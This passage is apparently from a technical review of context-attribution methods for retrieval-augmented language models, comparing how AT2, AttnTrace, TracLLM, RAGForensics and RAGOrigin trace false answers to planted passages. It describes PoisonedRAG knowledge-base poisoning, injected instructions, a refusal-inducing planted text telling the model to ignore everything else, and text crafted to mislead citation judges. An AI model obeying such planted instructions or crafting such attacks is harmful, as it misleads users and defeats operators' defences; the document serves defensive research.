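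*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most promising gradient-like method, which is designed to measure a large change instead of a small one. It runs the model once on the original context and once with every context token masked. For each operation inside the model, it divides the change in the output by the change in the input, then passes these ratios backwards as if they were ordinary slopes. When two multiplied quantities both change, it splits their joint effect equally between them. In the example with only the policy page, this replaces the slope of 0.40 with the full change of 3.85. The token scores always add up to the measured change in log-probability, keep their signs, and can be summed into passage scores.

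Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B by hiding facts among distracting text. The 10% of tokens it ranked highest included between 14% and 78% of the hidden evidence, depending on the task, compared with 8% to 53% for FlashTrace and 8% to 25% for AttnLRP. But on 48 HotpotQA questions, DeltaTrace found all the supporting sentences 85% of the time, compared with 88% for AttnLRP. It took about 11 seconds to attribute 16 examples, roughly as long as FlashTrace.

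DeltaTrace may also handle redundancy better than a plain gradient does. It masks the whole context at once, so it measures the combined effect of interchangeable passages and divides that effect among their scores. But Liang and colleagues tested it on evidence for the models' responses, not on planted falsehoods or deliberate copies, so we don't know how evenly it would divide the credit between the policy page and the forum post.

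## Attention scores: AT2 and AttnTrace

Attention weights take less computation than gradients because the model already produces them as it writes an answer, whereas gradients need an extra backward pass. The weights set how much information each step takes from each earlier token, so it seems natural to credit the passages with the most weight.

### Attention weights and the plain score

A language model passes each token's vector through a stack of layers. Every layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens into the current one. For the current token, a head gives each token j that it can draw on a raw score βⱼ, which depends on how well the two tokens' vectors match. It then turns the raw scores into attention weights:

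αⱼ = exp(βⱼ) / Σ exp(βᵢ)

The attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 1,024 sets of weights for every token it writes.

The plain attention score averages all of these weights. If a(t) is the average weight on context token t, taken over every layer, every head and every token of the answer, then

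score(sᵢ) = (1 / |sᵢ|) × Σ a(t)

where the sum runs over the tokens t in passage sᵢ, and |sᵢ| is their number. Simple variants remain in use. *InfoMem* (2026), which is about training agents to handle long contexts, defines two that use only the last layer. One adds up the weights on all the context's tokens, and the other takes the single strongest weight for each answer token.

In the example where either passage is enough, leave-one-out gives the policy page and the forum post almost no credit. Attention has an advantage here because it should divide between the two and give each a visible share. But attention weights are never negative, so a page with the correct 30-day limit could score just as highly. The weights also can't be used to tell whether either passage alone was enough or the model needed both.

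Researchers disagreed about whether attention scores explain a model's predictions well before anyone applied them to retrieved passages. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied older recurrent networks, mostly classifiers with one attention layer. The attention rankings agreed only weakly with leave-one-out rankings, with average correlations between 0.05 and 0.44 depending on the dataset. They could also often replace the attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected that the replacement test changed the weights separately for each input, without regard to the model that had learned them. When they trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, they found alternative weights, but less extreme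 ones than the replacement test had produced. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone should prefer attention to gradients and other methods designed to measure the importance of the input. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, judged the debate unlikely to end soon.

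For context attribution, attention weights only need to predict how the answer changes when someone removes a passage, which is easier to test. In the ContextCite tests, a plain average of the weights did this well on one model and badly on the other, and an investigator would not know in advance which kind of model they had.

### AT2: learning which heads to trust

The plain average weights every head equally, although heads do different jobs. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, illustrate this with a report on an American football game. Phi-3.5-mini wrote that the kicker Neil Rackers had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weights on those three numbers in the report, while two heads in other layers put them on words that seem unrelated. The average over all heads was highest for an apparently arbitrary token.

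Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), learns a coefficient for each head:

score(sᵢ) = Σ θₗₕ × aₗₕ(sᵢ)

The sum runs over every layer l and head h. The term aₗₕ(sᵢ) is the head's total weight on the passage's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₗₕ is the coefficient that sets how much the head counts. The coefficients come from ablations on a set of training examples:

1. For each example, record the attention weights with the full context in place.
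2. Run 32 random ablations, keeping each source with a probability of one half, and convert the answer's probability to log-odds each time.
3. Predict the result of each ablation by adding up the scores of the sources that remain.
4. Adjust the coefficients, which start out equal, until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measured log-odds across all the examples.

Like AT2, ContextCite fits a linear model to random ablations, but it fits a new one for every answer. AT2 fits its linear model once for each language model, then scores new answers using only their attention weights and the stored coefficients.

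Like ContextCite, AT2 cannot distinguish the either-is-enough example from the both-needed one, however well it learns the coefficients. It also loses the effect sizes that ContextCite keeps, because it is trained using a correlation, which ignores scale. The training rewards putting the ablations of one answer in the right order, not predicting how large their effects are. An investigator therefore can't tell from the scores whether removing the top passage would eliminate the false answer or barely change its probability.

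Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with 400 examples from each of four datasets: news summaries, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a set of Bing search queries with retrieved passages. They measured performance by the top-five log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score (LDS). AT2 beat plain attention and gradients on both measures. It did about as well as ContextCite run with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain attention did poorly. The results were similar when they traced a reasoning model's final response back to its written reasoning.

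This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about the effects of ablation. It also suggests that much of the earlier trouble came from averaging useful heads with useless ones. The LDS is biased towards both AT2 and ContextCite, so the log-probability drop is the better check.

On HotpotQA, the researchers kept only the passages that AT2 ranked highest and had the model answer again. The answers improved more than when ContextCite chose the passages using 32 ablations. This shows that AT2's top-ranked passages usually include the information the model needs, but it is little evidence of how well AT2 traces a false answer.

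### What AT2 costs, and how far it transfers

Training AT2 uses 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring an answer then takes less than half the time of one forward pass. That includes recomputing the attention weights, which is often necessary because fast implementations of attention don't store them. ContextCite with 32 ablations needs 32 passes per answer, so AT2 uses less compute overall after roughly 2,000 answers. An operator who checks answers every day would soon reach that number. Someone investigating a single incident would not, but they may not need to train anything, since AT2's PyPI page links to coefficients already learned for a few popular models.

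The coefficients transfer well between ordinary tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained one version on examples from the task they were testing and another on Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions, and the two performed about equally. Coefficients learned with single tokens as the sources also worked when the sources were whole sentences. But the coefficients have to be trained again for each new language model. The largest coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini lie in the middle layers, while those for Llama-3.1-8B are spread throughout the network.

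It is less certain that AT2 transfers to attacks. *AttnTrace* reports that, in tests on Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 was better than plain attention at finding injected instructions but worse at finding planted false passages. One explanation it offers is that the most useful attention heads differ from task to task. If so, training AT2 on examples with planted false passages should help an investigator who expects to find them.

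Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out two limits of attention itself. First, AT2's scores cannot represent interactions between parts of the context. Second, attention helps to form the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one the model writes. Suppose the model writes "90", which had a probability of 0.5, when "30" had a probability of 0.4. It probably drew on evidence for both. The page with the correct limit, 30, would then get credit for the answer "90", even though it made that answer less likely.

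### AttnTrace: top tokens and random subsets

AttnTrace, first released in August 2025 and later revised, shares three authors with TracLLM. It needs no training and weights all attention heads equally. Instead, it changes which tokens are averaged and which passages are in the context when attention is computed.

The choice of tokens matters because attention within a passage gathers on a few of them, often punctuation such as full stops. Researchers call these tokens *attention sinks*. The AttnTrace researchers suspect that the model uses them to collect the meaning of the sentence that came before, and that the small weights on the remaining tokens are mostly noise. They therefore average only the K tokens with the highest weights:

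e(C, sᵢ) = (1 / K) × Σ a(t), summed over the K highest-weighted tokens in sᵢ

If the passage has fewer than K tokens, the average covers all of them. Suppose a passage of 100 tokens has five with a weight of 0.01 and 95 with 0.0001, while every token in another 100-token passage has a weight of 0.0006. Both passages have a plain score of about 0.0006. With K = 5, the first passage scores 0.01, about 17 times as much as the second.

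The choice of passages matters because of redundancy. When several passages push the model towards the same answer, attention spreads over all of them and each one's score falls. AttnTrace draws B random subsets of the context, each containing a share ρ of the passages, and feeds the original answer to the model with each subset in turn. A passage's final score is

score(sᵢ) = (1 / B) × Σ e(C_b, sᵢ)

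where the sum runs over the subsets C_b that include sᵢ. In a smaller context, a passage has fewer copies to compete with.

| Setting | Default | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| K, tokens averaged per passage | 5 | Best between 5 and 10, with a gradual decline above that |
| ρ, share of passages in each subset | 0.4 | Accuracy rises with ρ, levels off, then falls as ρ nears 1 |
| B, number of subsets | 30 | Accuracy rises with B, then levels off |

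To estimate roughly how much the subsets help, suppose that a sole cause always receives the same amount of attention and that interchangeable copies split it equally. With two copies in a context of 50 passages, each copy gets 50% of a sole cause's score when the whole context is present and about 81% under the default subsets. With five copies, the subsets raise each copy's score from 20% to 47% of a sole cause's. The copies still dilute one another, but much less than under ContextCite, where each of five copies gets about 6% of a sole cause's weight.

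Random subsets also introduce noise. With the default settings, each passage appears in 12 of the 30 subsets on average, but this varies by chance. The formula always divides by 30, so if two equally influential passages appear 15 times and 9 times, the first scores about 67% higher than the second. This would rarely hide a passage that scores far above the rest, but it makes small differences in score hard to interpret. Dividing by the number of subsets that contain the passage would remove this source of error.

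When the model needs two passages together, both land in the same subset only about 16% of the time. AttnTrace can still give one a high score without the other, because it supplies the answer and records where the attention goes rather than checking whether the answer is still probable. On TracLLM's two-part attacks, it found the planted passages at least as often as TracLLM did. The researchers attribute this to each answer token already combining information from everything before it, which makes a search over combinations unnecessary.

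AttnTrace spends most of its computation on the subsets. It took about 6 to 44 seconds on average to score an answer from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the dataset, while TracLLM took minutes. Each subset takes about a second or less, and the subsets can run in parallel on several processors. Because each subset is shorter than the full context, using subsets also reduces the memory needed, from 74.8 to 39.9 gigabytes for a context of 30,000 tokens.

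### The bound on the maximum weight

AttnTrace proves an upper limit on the attention weight that a single head can give to any one of m context tokens, each of which can lead the model to the answer. If all m tokens have the same raw score, they share the attention equally, so none can have a weight above 1/m. The limit rises as their key vectors (the vectors that the head matches against the current token) become more different from one another, because one token may then stand out. Planted passages with the same purpose tend to contain similar tokens, so AttnTrace concludes that adding more of them lowers the limit.

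That conclusion holds only while the tokens are very similar. In the proof, the allowance for differences between tokens also grows with m, and it eventually outweighs the effect of sharing. If the tokens' raw scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 0.73 for two tokens and 0.51 for eight, but it rises to 0.96 for 128, which rules out almost no weights. The limit also applies only to the largest possible weight and doesn't determine the actual weights.

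The measurements are more persuasive. The researchers used a published attack, PoisonedRAG, to add increasing numbers of false passages to HotpotQA contexts, and removed genuine passages to keep the length constant. The largest attention weight on any planted token, averaged over questions and layers, fell steadily as the number of planted passages rose. In one example with ten planted passages, the key vectors of the passages' final tokens also clustered, as they must for the argument to hold.

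### Does high attention mean influence?

The main objection to all these scores is that attention may accompany influence without measuring it. A weight shows how much a head takes from a token's position, but not where that information came from or how it affects the answer. In a model that reads from left to right, the full stop at the end of one passage can hold information from earlier passages, so the score may credit the wrong one. Jain and Wallace suspected a similar mixing in recurrent networks. Using random subsets of the passages should reduce this problem, because neighbouring passages often land in different subsets.

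AttnTrace does, however, test its scores by deleting the passages that rank highest. Its researchers planted three malicious passages per question and removed the five with the highest scores. For a simple injected instruction, the attacker's answer appeared 77% of the time before removal and 1% afterwards. For PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the rate fell from 49% to 4%, compared with 6% when there was no attack. Results were similar for most of the other models tested. The clearest exception was Llama-3.1-70B, where PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 51% to 11%, compared with 3% when there was no attack. AttnTrace also held up well when the researchers themselves tried to evade it.

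Deleting the five passages is itself an ablation, so it answers the objection for the group as a whole. If the false answer disappears, the remaining context does not produce it, whatever the attention weights mean. That may be enough for an operator who wants to stop the answer, but it does not show that each of the five influenced the model. In the PoisonedRAG test, at least two of the five had to be genuine passages, and they were deleted along with the planted ones.

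Planted passages are also a favourable case, because they usually did cause the answer. The objection is stronger when a passage matches the answer but didn't cause it. If a model would write "90 days" from memory, it could still attend to a forum post with the same figure when writing "90", even though removing the post would change nothing. AT2's results are more direct evidence against the objection, because they compare the predicted and measured effects of randomly removing parts of ordinary contexts, but they are also averages over many answers.

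It is therefore safer to use attention to select candidate passages and ablation to test them. Once attention has narrowed a long context to a few passages, an investigator can ablate every combination of them, as can be done with ContextCite's top-ranked passages, to see whether they mattered and whether they were interchangeable or worked jointly.

AttnTrace also helped to detect attacks by selecting the passages for a detector to check. DataSentinel, a program that detects injected instructions, had not been trained on long contexts and flagged every clean one as malicious. When it was given only the three passages with the highest scores from each context, it flagged 6% of the clean contexts. But it also missed up to 21% of the successful attacks, depending on the type, whereas it had previously missed none because it flagged everything.

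## A shared test: finding planted false passages

Most of the methods described so far come with their own tests, so their accuracy figures can't be compared directly. Wang and colleagues built a common test for TracLLM by planting false or manipulative passages among genuine ones, and the AttnTrace paper later reused it. Together, the two papers cover ten methods on the same questions.

### How the test works

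Half of the test uses long documents with injected instructions. Wang and colleagues took 100 documents each from MuSiQue (Wikipedia paragraphs with questions that need several facts), NarrativeQA (stories) and QMSum (meeting transcripts). The average length ranges from about 10,600 to 18,400 words, depending on the dataset. GPT-3.5 generated a wrong answer to each question. At five random points in each document, the researchers inserted an instruction to give that wrong answer. They then cut the document into 100-word passages and counted a passage as planted if it contained any part of the instruction.

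The other half plants false texts in knowledge bases, using the attack that Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) describe in *PoisonedRAG*. They chose 100 questions for each of three knowledge bases, Natural Questions (about 2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS MARCO (8.8 million). They gave each question a false answer, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the chief executive of OpenAI?", and had GPT-4 write five short texts that present it as fact. Each text had to resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to pick it. It also had to make a model give the false answer when it was the only passage in the context. If a draft failed that check, GPT-4 wrote another, and on average it needed fewer than three attempts.

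In the original experiments, the retriever returned only five passages per question, so the context consisted almost entirely of planted texts. PaLM 2 gave the false answer to between 91% and 99% of the questions. Attribution would reveal little in such a context, because nearly any passage it picked would be a planted one. Wang and colleagues made the task harder by retrieving 50 passages, five of them planted and about 45 genuine.

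Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the output contained the false answer. To check this rule, they read the answers to the Natural Questions set themselves. The success rates they found by reading were usually slightly lower than the automatic ones, and the two never differed by more than eight percentage points.

By default, Llama-3.1-8B writes the answers and supplies the probabilities, gradients or attention weights that a method needs. Every method returns five passages.

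### Results for ten methods

The table shows the lowest and highest results that *AttnTrace* reports across the three datasets in each half of the test. Times are in seconds per answer on A100 processors. The top row gives the calculated score for picking five passages at random.

| Method | Injected instructions: precision | Injected instructions: seconds | False texts: precision | False texts: seconds |
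|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks | 0.03–0.06 | – | 0.10 | – |
| Gradients | 0.05–0.08 | 7–11 | 0.11–0.33 | 1–2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 | 0.24–0.34 | 19–33 |
| Asking the model to cite | 0.21–0.25 | 2–3 | 0.61–0.74 | 1 |
| AT2 | 0.86–0.95 | 3–4 | 0.60–0.66 | 1–2 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.68–0.79 | 418–1,043 | 0.71–0.82 | 108–152 |
| ContextCite | 0.72–0.90 | 362–648 | 0.74–0.83 | 102–180 |
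| Plain attention | 0.72–0.81 | 2–3 | 0.75–0.87 | 1 |
| Single-passage scores | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 | 0.74–0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 | 0.78–0.89 | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 19–44 | 0.89–0.96 | 6–9 |

For the false texts, precision and recall are almost identical because there are five planted texts and five returned passages. In the long documents, recall is lower than precision because an instruction sometimes crosses the boundary between two passages, so both count as planted. The published figures imply about six planted passages per document. Even if all five returned passages were planted, recall would therefore be about 0.8, so AttnTrace's recall of 0.81 on MuSiQue is close to the best possible.

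Wang and colleagues chose settings that made ContextCite and Shapley sampling take about as long as TracLLM. They gave ContextCite 500 ablations and Shapley sampling five or ten random orders. With 64 ablations, which they list as its default, ContextCite would take roughly an eighth of the time and probably be less accurate.

### Why the methods score as they do

Leave-one-out does badly because the test plants five passages that lead to the same false answer, so removing one leaves four others that produce it. It still beats random picks, probably because exact scores preserve small differences between a planted passage and an irrelevant one.

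Planting five copies per question also makes leave-one-out look worse than it would on ordinary contexts. Its precision here is 0.24, compared with 0.82 for Shapley values, even though the Shapley values are only rough estimates from sampling. Nematov and colleagues found a much smaller gap between leave-one-out and exact Shapley values on unaltered Natural Questions contexts. The two studies measure different things, but the planted copies probably account for much of the wider gap here.

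Gradients barely beat random picks on five of the six datasets. Noise in long contexts and redundancy among the copies could both contribute, but neither explains the results for another model, Qwen-2-7B. There, the gradient method's precision on the false texts was between 0 and 0.03, well below the 0.10 expected from random picks, so the method must tend to rank genuine passages higher. Length is a likely reason, because the gradient score is biased towards long passages. GPT-4 wrote the planted texts to a limit of about 30 words, which probably makes them shorter than many genuine passages even with the question added.

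By contrast, this test favors single-passage scores. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each false text until that text alone produced the false answer, which is almost exactly what a single-passage score measures. An injected instruction also works alone. So single-passage scoring, one of the simplest methods, comes within 0.04 of TracLLM's precision on every dataset and takes about a hundredth of the time on long documents. TracLLM also uses single-passage scores as one of its three components, so part of its accuracy here must come from them.

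The sampled Shapley values use too few random orders, which can leave a copy with almost no credit. The chance that this happens to at least one of the five copies falls from 96% with five orders to 48% with ten and 6% with 20. Wang and colleagues also ran the long documents with 20 orders, and precision rose from 0.68–0.79 to 0.93–0.98, about the same as TracLLM's. But each answer then took 28 to 71 minutes, compared with 6 to 11 for TracLLM. On this test, TracLLM's search over groups saves time but finds hardly anything that a thorough Shapley estimate would miss.

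ContextCite depends on the ablations that happen to remove every copy. With five copies, about 16 out of 500 ablations do this. With 64 ablations, only two would on average, and there would be a 13% chance that none did. This helps explain why ContextCite does worse here than in its own test, where each context had only one injection.

The results for attention are harder to interpret. Plain attention takes about a second for the false texts and is about as precise as ContextCite. AT2 beats plain attention only on the instructions. AttnTrace has the highest precision, or ties for it, on all six datasets. It uses random subsets of the context, so each copy competes with fewer passages for the model's attention, which should help when there are five copies.

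However, attention may also benefit from the wording of the planted passages. They nearly always contain the false answer, and few genuine passages do, so a method can do well by finding text that matches the answer, whether or not that text influenced the model. Wang and colleagues tested a baseline that ranks passages by the similarity of their embeddings to the answer, without running the language model that wrote the answer. On MuSiQue it reached a precision of 0.72, the same as ContextCite with 500 ablations. A purely corroborative method can therefore do respectably on a test meant to grade contributive ones. The baseline still falls well short of TracLLM's 0.94, so matching alone does not explain TracLLM's result.

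The ranking is similar for Qwen-2-7B, except that AttnTrace no longer leads on injected instructions. AttnTrace and single-passage scores both had a precision of 0.93–0.94 there, but single-passage scores took about a fifth of the time. On the false texts, AttnTrace kept a clear lead, with a precision of 0.95–0.99 compared with 0.80–0.89 for TracLLM.

### Fewer copies, and passages that work only together

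An attacker may plant fewer than five passages, and an honest mistake may have only one source. Wang and colleagues varied the number of planted passages and compared TracLLM with single-passage scores. The table gives recall because each method must still return five passages, so even a perfect method's precision can't be much above 0.6 with three planted passages, or 0.2 with one.

| Planted passages | Instructions: single-passage | Instructions: TracLLM | False texts: single-passage | False texts: TracLLM |
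|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Three interchangeable | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Five interchangeable | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Two that work only together | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

TracLLM's advantage is largest when there is one planted passage and almost vanishes when there are five. Wang and colleagues suggest that it isolates a passage better because it considers each one in combination with others. A more specific explanation is that TracLLM uses the highest of three scores, including leave-one-out, which is high when a passage is the sole cause of the answer. Leave-one-out can therefore raise the ranking of a passage that single-passage scores rank too low, but it doesn't help when there are five copies. The ten-method comparison doesn't test a single planted passage, where leave-one-out should do best, so leave-one-out's poor results in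 that comparison are not enough reason to reject it.

In the last row, the model needs both planted passages, as in the earlier example of a false claim in an entertainment magazine and an instruction to answer from it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers because it was better than Llama-3.1-8B at combining the two passages. It gave the false answer to 65% of the questions with instructions and 75% of those with false texts. Wang and colleagues generated a new answer from each reduced context and used BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases, to compare it with the original, rather than using GPT-4o-mini's probabilities. Even with this rougher measure, TracLLM found nearly all the planted passages. Single-passage scores missed most of them, as expected when neither passage has its full effect alone.

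The AttnTrace paper repeats this test. AttnTrace found 98% of the planted instructions and 99% of the planted false texts, while TracLLM found 98% and 91%. AttnTrace took 9 to 21 seconds per answer, and TracLLM took 150 to 389. The paper also tests an attack that splits one instruction into four pieces and scatters them through the document. AttnTrace found 77–87% of the pieces when it returned five passages and 88–98% when it returned ten. Models mostly resist this attack, so the researchers removed the user's own instruction. The results are good evidence that attention can pick up joint causes, but this set-up is further from normal use.

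Passage size also affects the scores. With three injected instructions on MuSiQue, AttnTrace's precision was 0.57 when each unit was a paragraph, 0.69 with 100-word passages and 0.91 with single sentences. Recall fell from 1.0 to 0.93 to 0.69. One instruction can span several sentences but usually fits inside one paragraph, so smaller units mean more planted units to find. With all three unit sizes, removing the five highest-scoring units cut the rate of false answers from 77% to between 1% and 3%. Precision figures are therefore not comparable between tests that use different units or different numbers of planted passages.

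### Whether the false answer disappears

An operator wants to know whether deleting the passages a method finds will stop the false answer. Wang and colleagues planted three false passages per question, deleted the five passages that TracLLM ranked highest, and had the model answer again.

| Dataset | False answers with no attack | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0% | 77% | 3% |
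| NarrativeQA | 0% | 96% | 2% |
| QMSum | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Natural Questions | 5% | 50% | 7% |
| HotpotQA | 17% | 68% | 19% |
| MS MARCO | 9% | 39% | 16% |

The 19% for HotpotQA is the highest rate, but the model gives the same false answers 17% of the time with no planted text. Removal undid about 96% of the attack's effect on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions, but only about 77% on MS MARCO. TracLLM probably left more planted texts in place on MS MARCO, since its recall was also lowest there in the test with five.

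The papers do not report these before-and-after rates for leave-one-out, ContextCite or single-passage scores, so we can't tell how much worse a method that needs less computation would be at stopping false answers. The rate also covers only the attacker's chosen answer, so a removal counts as a success even if the model then gives a different wrong answer or says that it doesn't know. This matters because, with three planted passages and five deletions, some genuine passages are usually deleted too.

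The pattern holds for many other attacks. Wang and colleagues tested 13 in all, including texts that make a model refuse to answer and false records in an AI agent's memory. The false-answer rate after removal was 8% or lower for every attack except the default one on MS MARCO and HotpotQA.

*AttnTrace* also traces answers from closed models, using Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in to compute the attention weights. GPT-5, the newest closed model tested, gave the false answer to 60% of the MuSiQue questions and 42% of the Natural Questions ones. Removing the traced passages lowered these rates to 0% and 4%, no higher than without an attack. Across the six closed models, recall was 0.87–0.92 for the instructions and 0.93–1.00 for the false texts. Llama's attention can't be used to determine what GPT-5 relied on, but both models could draw the false answer only from the same few passages. A stand-in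 would be less reliable when the passages are ambiguous and the two models read them differently.

### Asking a model to cite the planted passages

A much simpler approach is to show a model the passages, the question and the answer, and ask which five passages contributed most. Llama-3.1-8B did this badly for injected instructions and moderately well for false texts. This makes sense because a false text, unlike an instruction, looks like evidence for the answer. The long documents also contain two to four times as many passages to choose from.

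Stronger models do better, though size is not the only factor. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.63–0.83 on the instructions and 0.77–0.88 on the false texts. It beat TracLLM on HotpotQA, by 0.88 to 0.80, and was about equal to it on the other two knowledge bases. The much smaller Qwen-2-7B reached 0.86–0.92 on the false texts but only 0.11–0.16 on the instructions. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and neither paper measures how well the strongest models of 2026 cite.

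GPT-4o read the passages and judged which ones best accounted for each answer. It had not written the answers, so it could not have been reporting what caused them. This kind of judgment works when the falsehood is stated plainly in five of 50 passages. It would be much less dependable when the answering model drew its answer from memory or misread a passage.

Someone who controls a planted passage can also add text meant to steer the citations. When Wang and colleagues did this, GPT-4o's precision fell to 0.37–0.55 on the false texts and 0.44–0.57 on the instructions. The TracLLM figures they list alongside these are the same as in the main comparison, so they apparently come from passages without the added text. TracLLM never asks a model to cite its sources, so such text should be less effective against it, but this comparison does not test that. An operator can still use a model's citations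 as a quick first check, as long as they don't rule out a passage because the model didn't cite it.

### Replication, and how lifelike the test is

One research group, at Pennsylvania State University, wrote both the TracLLM and AttnTrace papers, and three of its members also helped to write *PoisonedRAG*, so the same people designed the attack, the test and the two methods that do best overall. That is normal in a young field, and they have released their code, but it leaves room for choices that happen to favour their own methods. The AttnTrace paper also almost certainly reuses the TracLLM paper's results for the seven methods compared there, since the running times match to a tenth of a second. It is therefore not a fresh check on the earlier paper.

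No other group appears to have published a repeat of the ten-method comparison. In the closest work, *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran PoisonedRAG and other attacks on the same three knowledge bases. They mainly compared a tracer built only for poisoned knowledge bases with several defences against poisoning, so their work provides little evidence about how general attribution methods rank. Their tracer did identify almost all of PoisonedRAG's texts, which confirms that these are easy to tell from genuine ones with the right tool. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) runs ContextCite, TracLLM and the AttriBoT version of leave-one-out, but uses them to tell whether an answer came from the context or from the model's memory.

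Planted falsehoods are also easier to trace than honest errors, because each false text in this test is written only to produce one short answer, states it outright and resembles the question. Real documents are messier, and Cui and Liu (2026) point out in *Needle-in-RAG* that the harmful part may be a short claim or hidden instruction inside an otherwise sound passage. A method that scores whole passages could find the right one, but the operator would still have to work out which sentence was false or delete good information along with it.

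According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the PoisonedRAG attack works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. If so, the false answers traced in this test come mainly from questions where few retrieved texts contained the correct answer. An outdated policy page that misleads a model despite several correct pages would be harder to trace, because the correct pages also mention return periods, so the model may attend to them and the attribution method may credit them.

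Wang and colleagues also tested TracLLM on ordinary answers, with nothing planted. They used it to pick the one passage that contributed most to each of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to Natural Questions, then asked GPT-4o-mini whether that passage supported the answer. It did in 77% of cases. In the other 23%, TracLLM may have picked the wrong passage, or it may have correctly picked a passage that Llama had misread. Checking for support can't distinguish between these, and someone investigating an accidental error hopes to find the second kind.

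## Tracing poisoned entries in the knowledge base: RAGForensics, RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter

Deleting the passages that caused a false answer works only if the knowledge base holds no others like them. Suppose an attacker plants 12 versions of one falsehood and the retriever returns five passages per question. An attribution method might correctly identify all five as planted. But once the operator deletes them, the next five move up the ranking and the model gives the same false answer. The shared test largely avoided this problem because it retrieved 50 passages, enough to include all five planted ones.

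Tracing within a knowledge base extends the search from the few passages in the model's context to millions of texts, nearly all of which the model did not see when it wrote the answer. An operator also needs to delete some texts that played no part in the reported answer but would cause it the next time someone asked.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, state the goal formally. Let D be the knowledge base, q the question and t the wrong answer. The task is to find a set of texts P such that

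LLM(q, top K of D without P) does not match t

where the retriever chooses the top K texts again after the deletion. Deleting the whole knowledge base would usually achieve this, so a useful system must also leave genuine texts alone.

### RAGForensics: retrieve, judge, remove, repeat

RAGForensics, published in April 2025, starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported:

1. Retrieve the K texts closest to the question, leaving out any that the system has already flagged.
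2. Show a language model each text together with the question and the wrong answer, and ask whether the text is responsible.
3. Flag the texts that this judge holds responsible.
4. Repeat until the judge has cleared K texts.

The judge has to examine more texts when the attacker plants more. With 40 planted texts and K = 5, it has to examine at least 45.

RAGForensics prompts its judge to decide whether a text is meant to induce the reported answer, "regardless of whether it is correct". The judge therefore doesn't need to know the correct answer, but its decision depends entirely on how it interprets the text. RAGForensics never tests a text's effect on the answering model before flagging it, so it is closer to corroborative than to contributive attribution.

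Zhang and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO with three attacks: two versions of PoisonedRAG and an injected instruction. They planted five texts per question, retrieved five texts at a time, and collected 50 wrong answers for each attack on each dataset. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and judged the texts. It flagged 0.4% to 2.7% of the genuine texts and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. At a false-positive rate of 2%, a judge that reads five genuine texts per question wrongly flags about one text for every ten questions.

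For comparison, they asked the answering model to explain which texts it had used. This method missed 17% to 33% of the PoisonedRAG texts but found nearly all the injected instructions.

After the researchers deleted the flagged texts, the model no longer gave the attacker's answer on two datasets, but it still did so for 6% to 12% of the HotpotQA questions. It correctly answered only 40% to 56% of the questions on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 80% to 84% on MS MARCO. To correct the remaining errors, the researchers had a language model write a short text stating the correct answer, put a marker around it, and told the answering model to trust marked texts over others. Accuracy rose to 96–100%, which is unsurprising because the operator has to supply the correct answer. An attacker who learned the marker could also use it.

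RAGForensics did much worse on attacks that make a model refuse to answer. In the later RAGOrigin study, Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on four such attacks, and it missed 36% to 88% of the planted texts. After they deleted the texts it flagged, the model still refused to answer 55% to 97% of the questions.

In one example, the judge wrongly cleared a planted text that repeated a question about elephants and Gajabrishta, followed by an instruction to ignore everything else and reply that the model could not provide false or misleading information. The judge cleared it on the grounds that the text only restated the question and that the reply was a standard disclaimer. RobustRAG, a defence that compares keywords, also failed to expose the attack. When a model was given the planted text alone, the keywords in its new reply did not match those in the reported one, so RobustRAG cleared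 the text.

### RAGOrigin: a responsibility score and an automatic cut-off

The seven-person RAGForensics team and two other researchers released RAGOrigin in September 2025. It relies less on a judge's reading of the texts than RAGForensics does, and more on how models behave when given them.

RAGOrigin ranks the knowledge base by similarity to the question and takes the texts in batches of K. It gives the answering model each batch as its only context, and a judge model checks only whether the new answer matches the wrong one. The search stops once half of the batches tested so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first batch reproduces it and the second does not, the search stops after two batches, or ten texts when K = 5. If 40 planted texts fill the first eight batches, the search continues through eight more and covers 80 texts.

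It then computes three scores for each text u that the search covered:

- ES(u) is the similarity between the embeddings of the text and the question.
- SC(u) is the average log-probability of the question's tokens when the text comes before them.
- GC(u) is the average log-probability of the wrong answer's tokens, given the text and the question.

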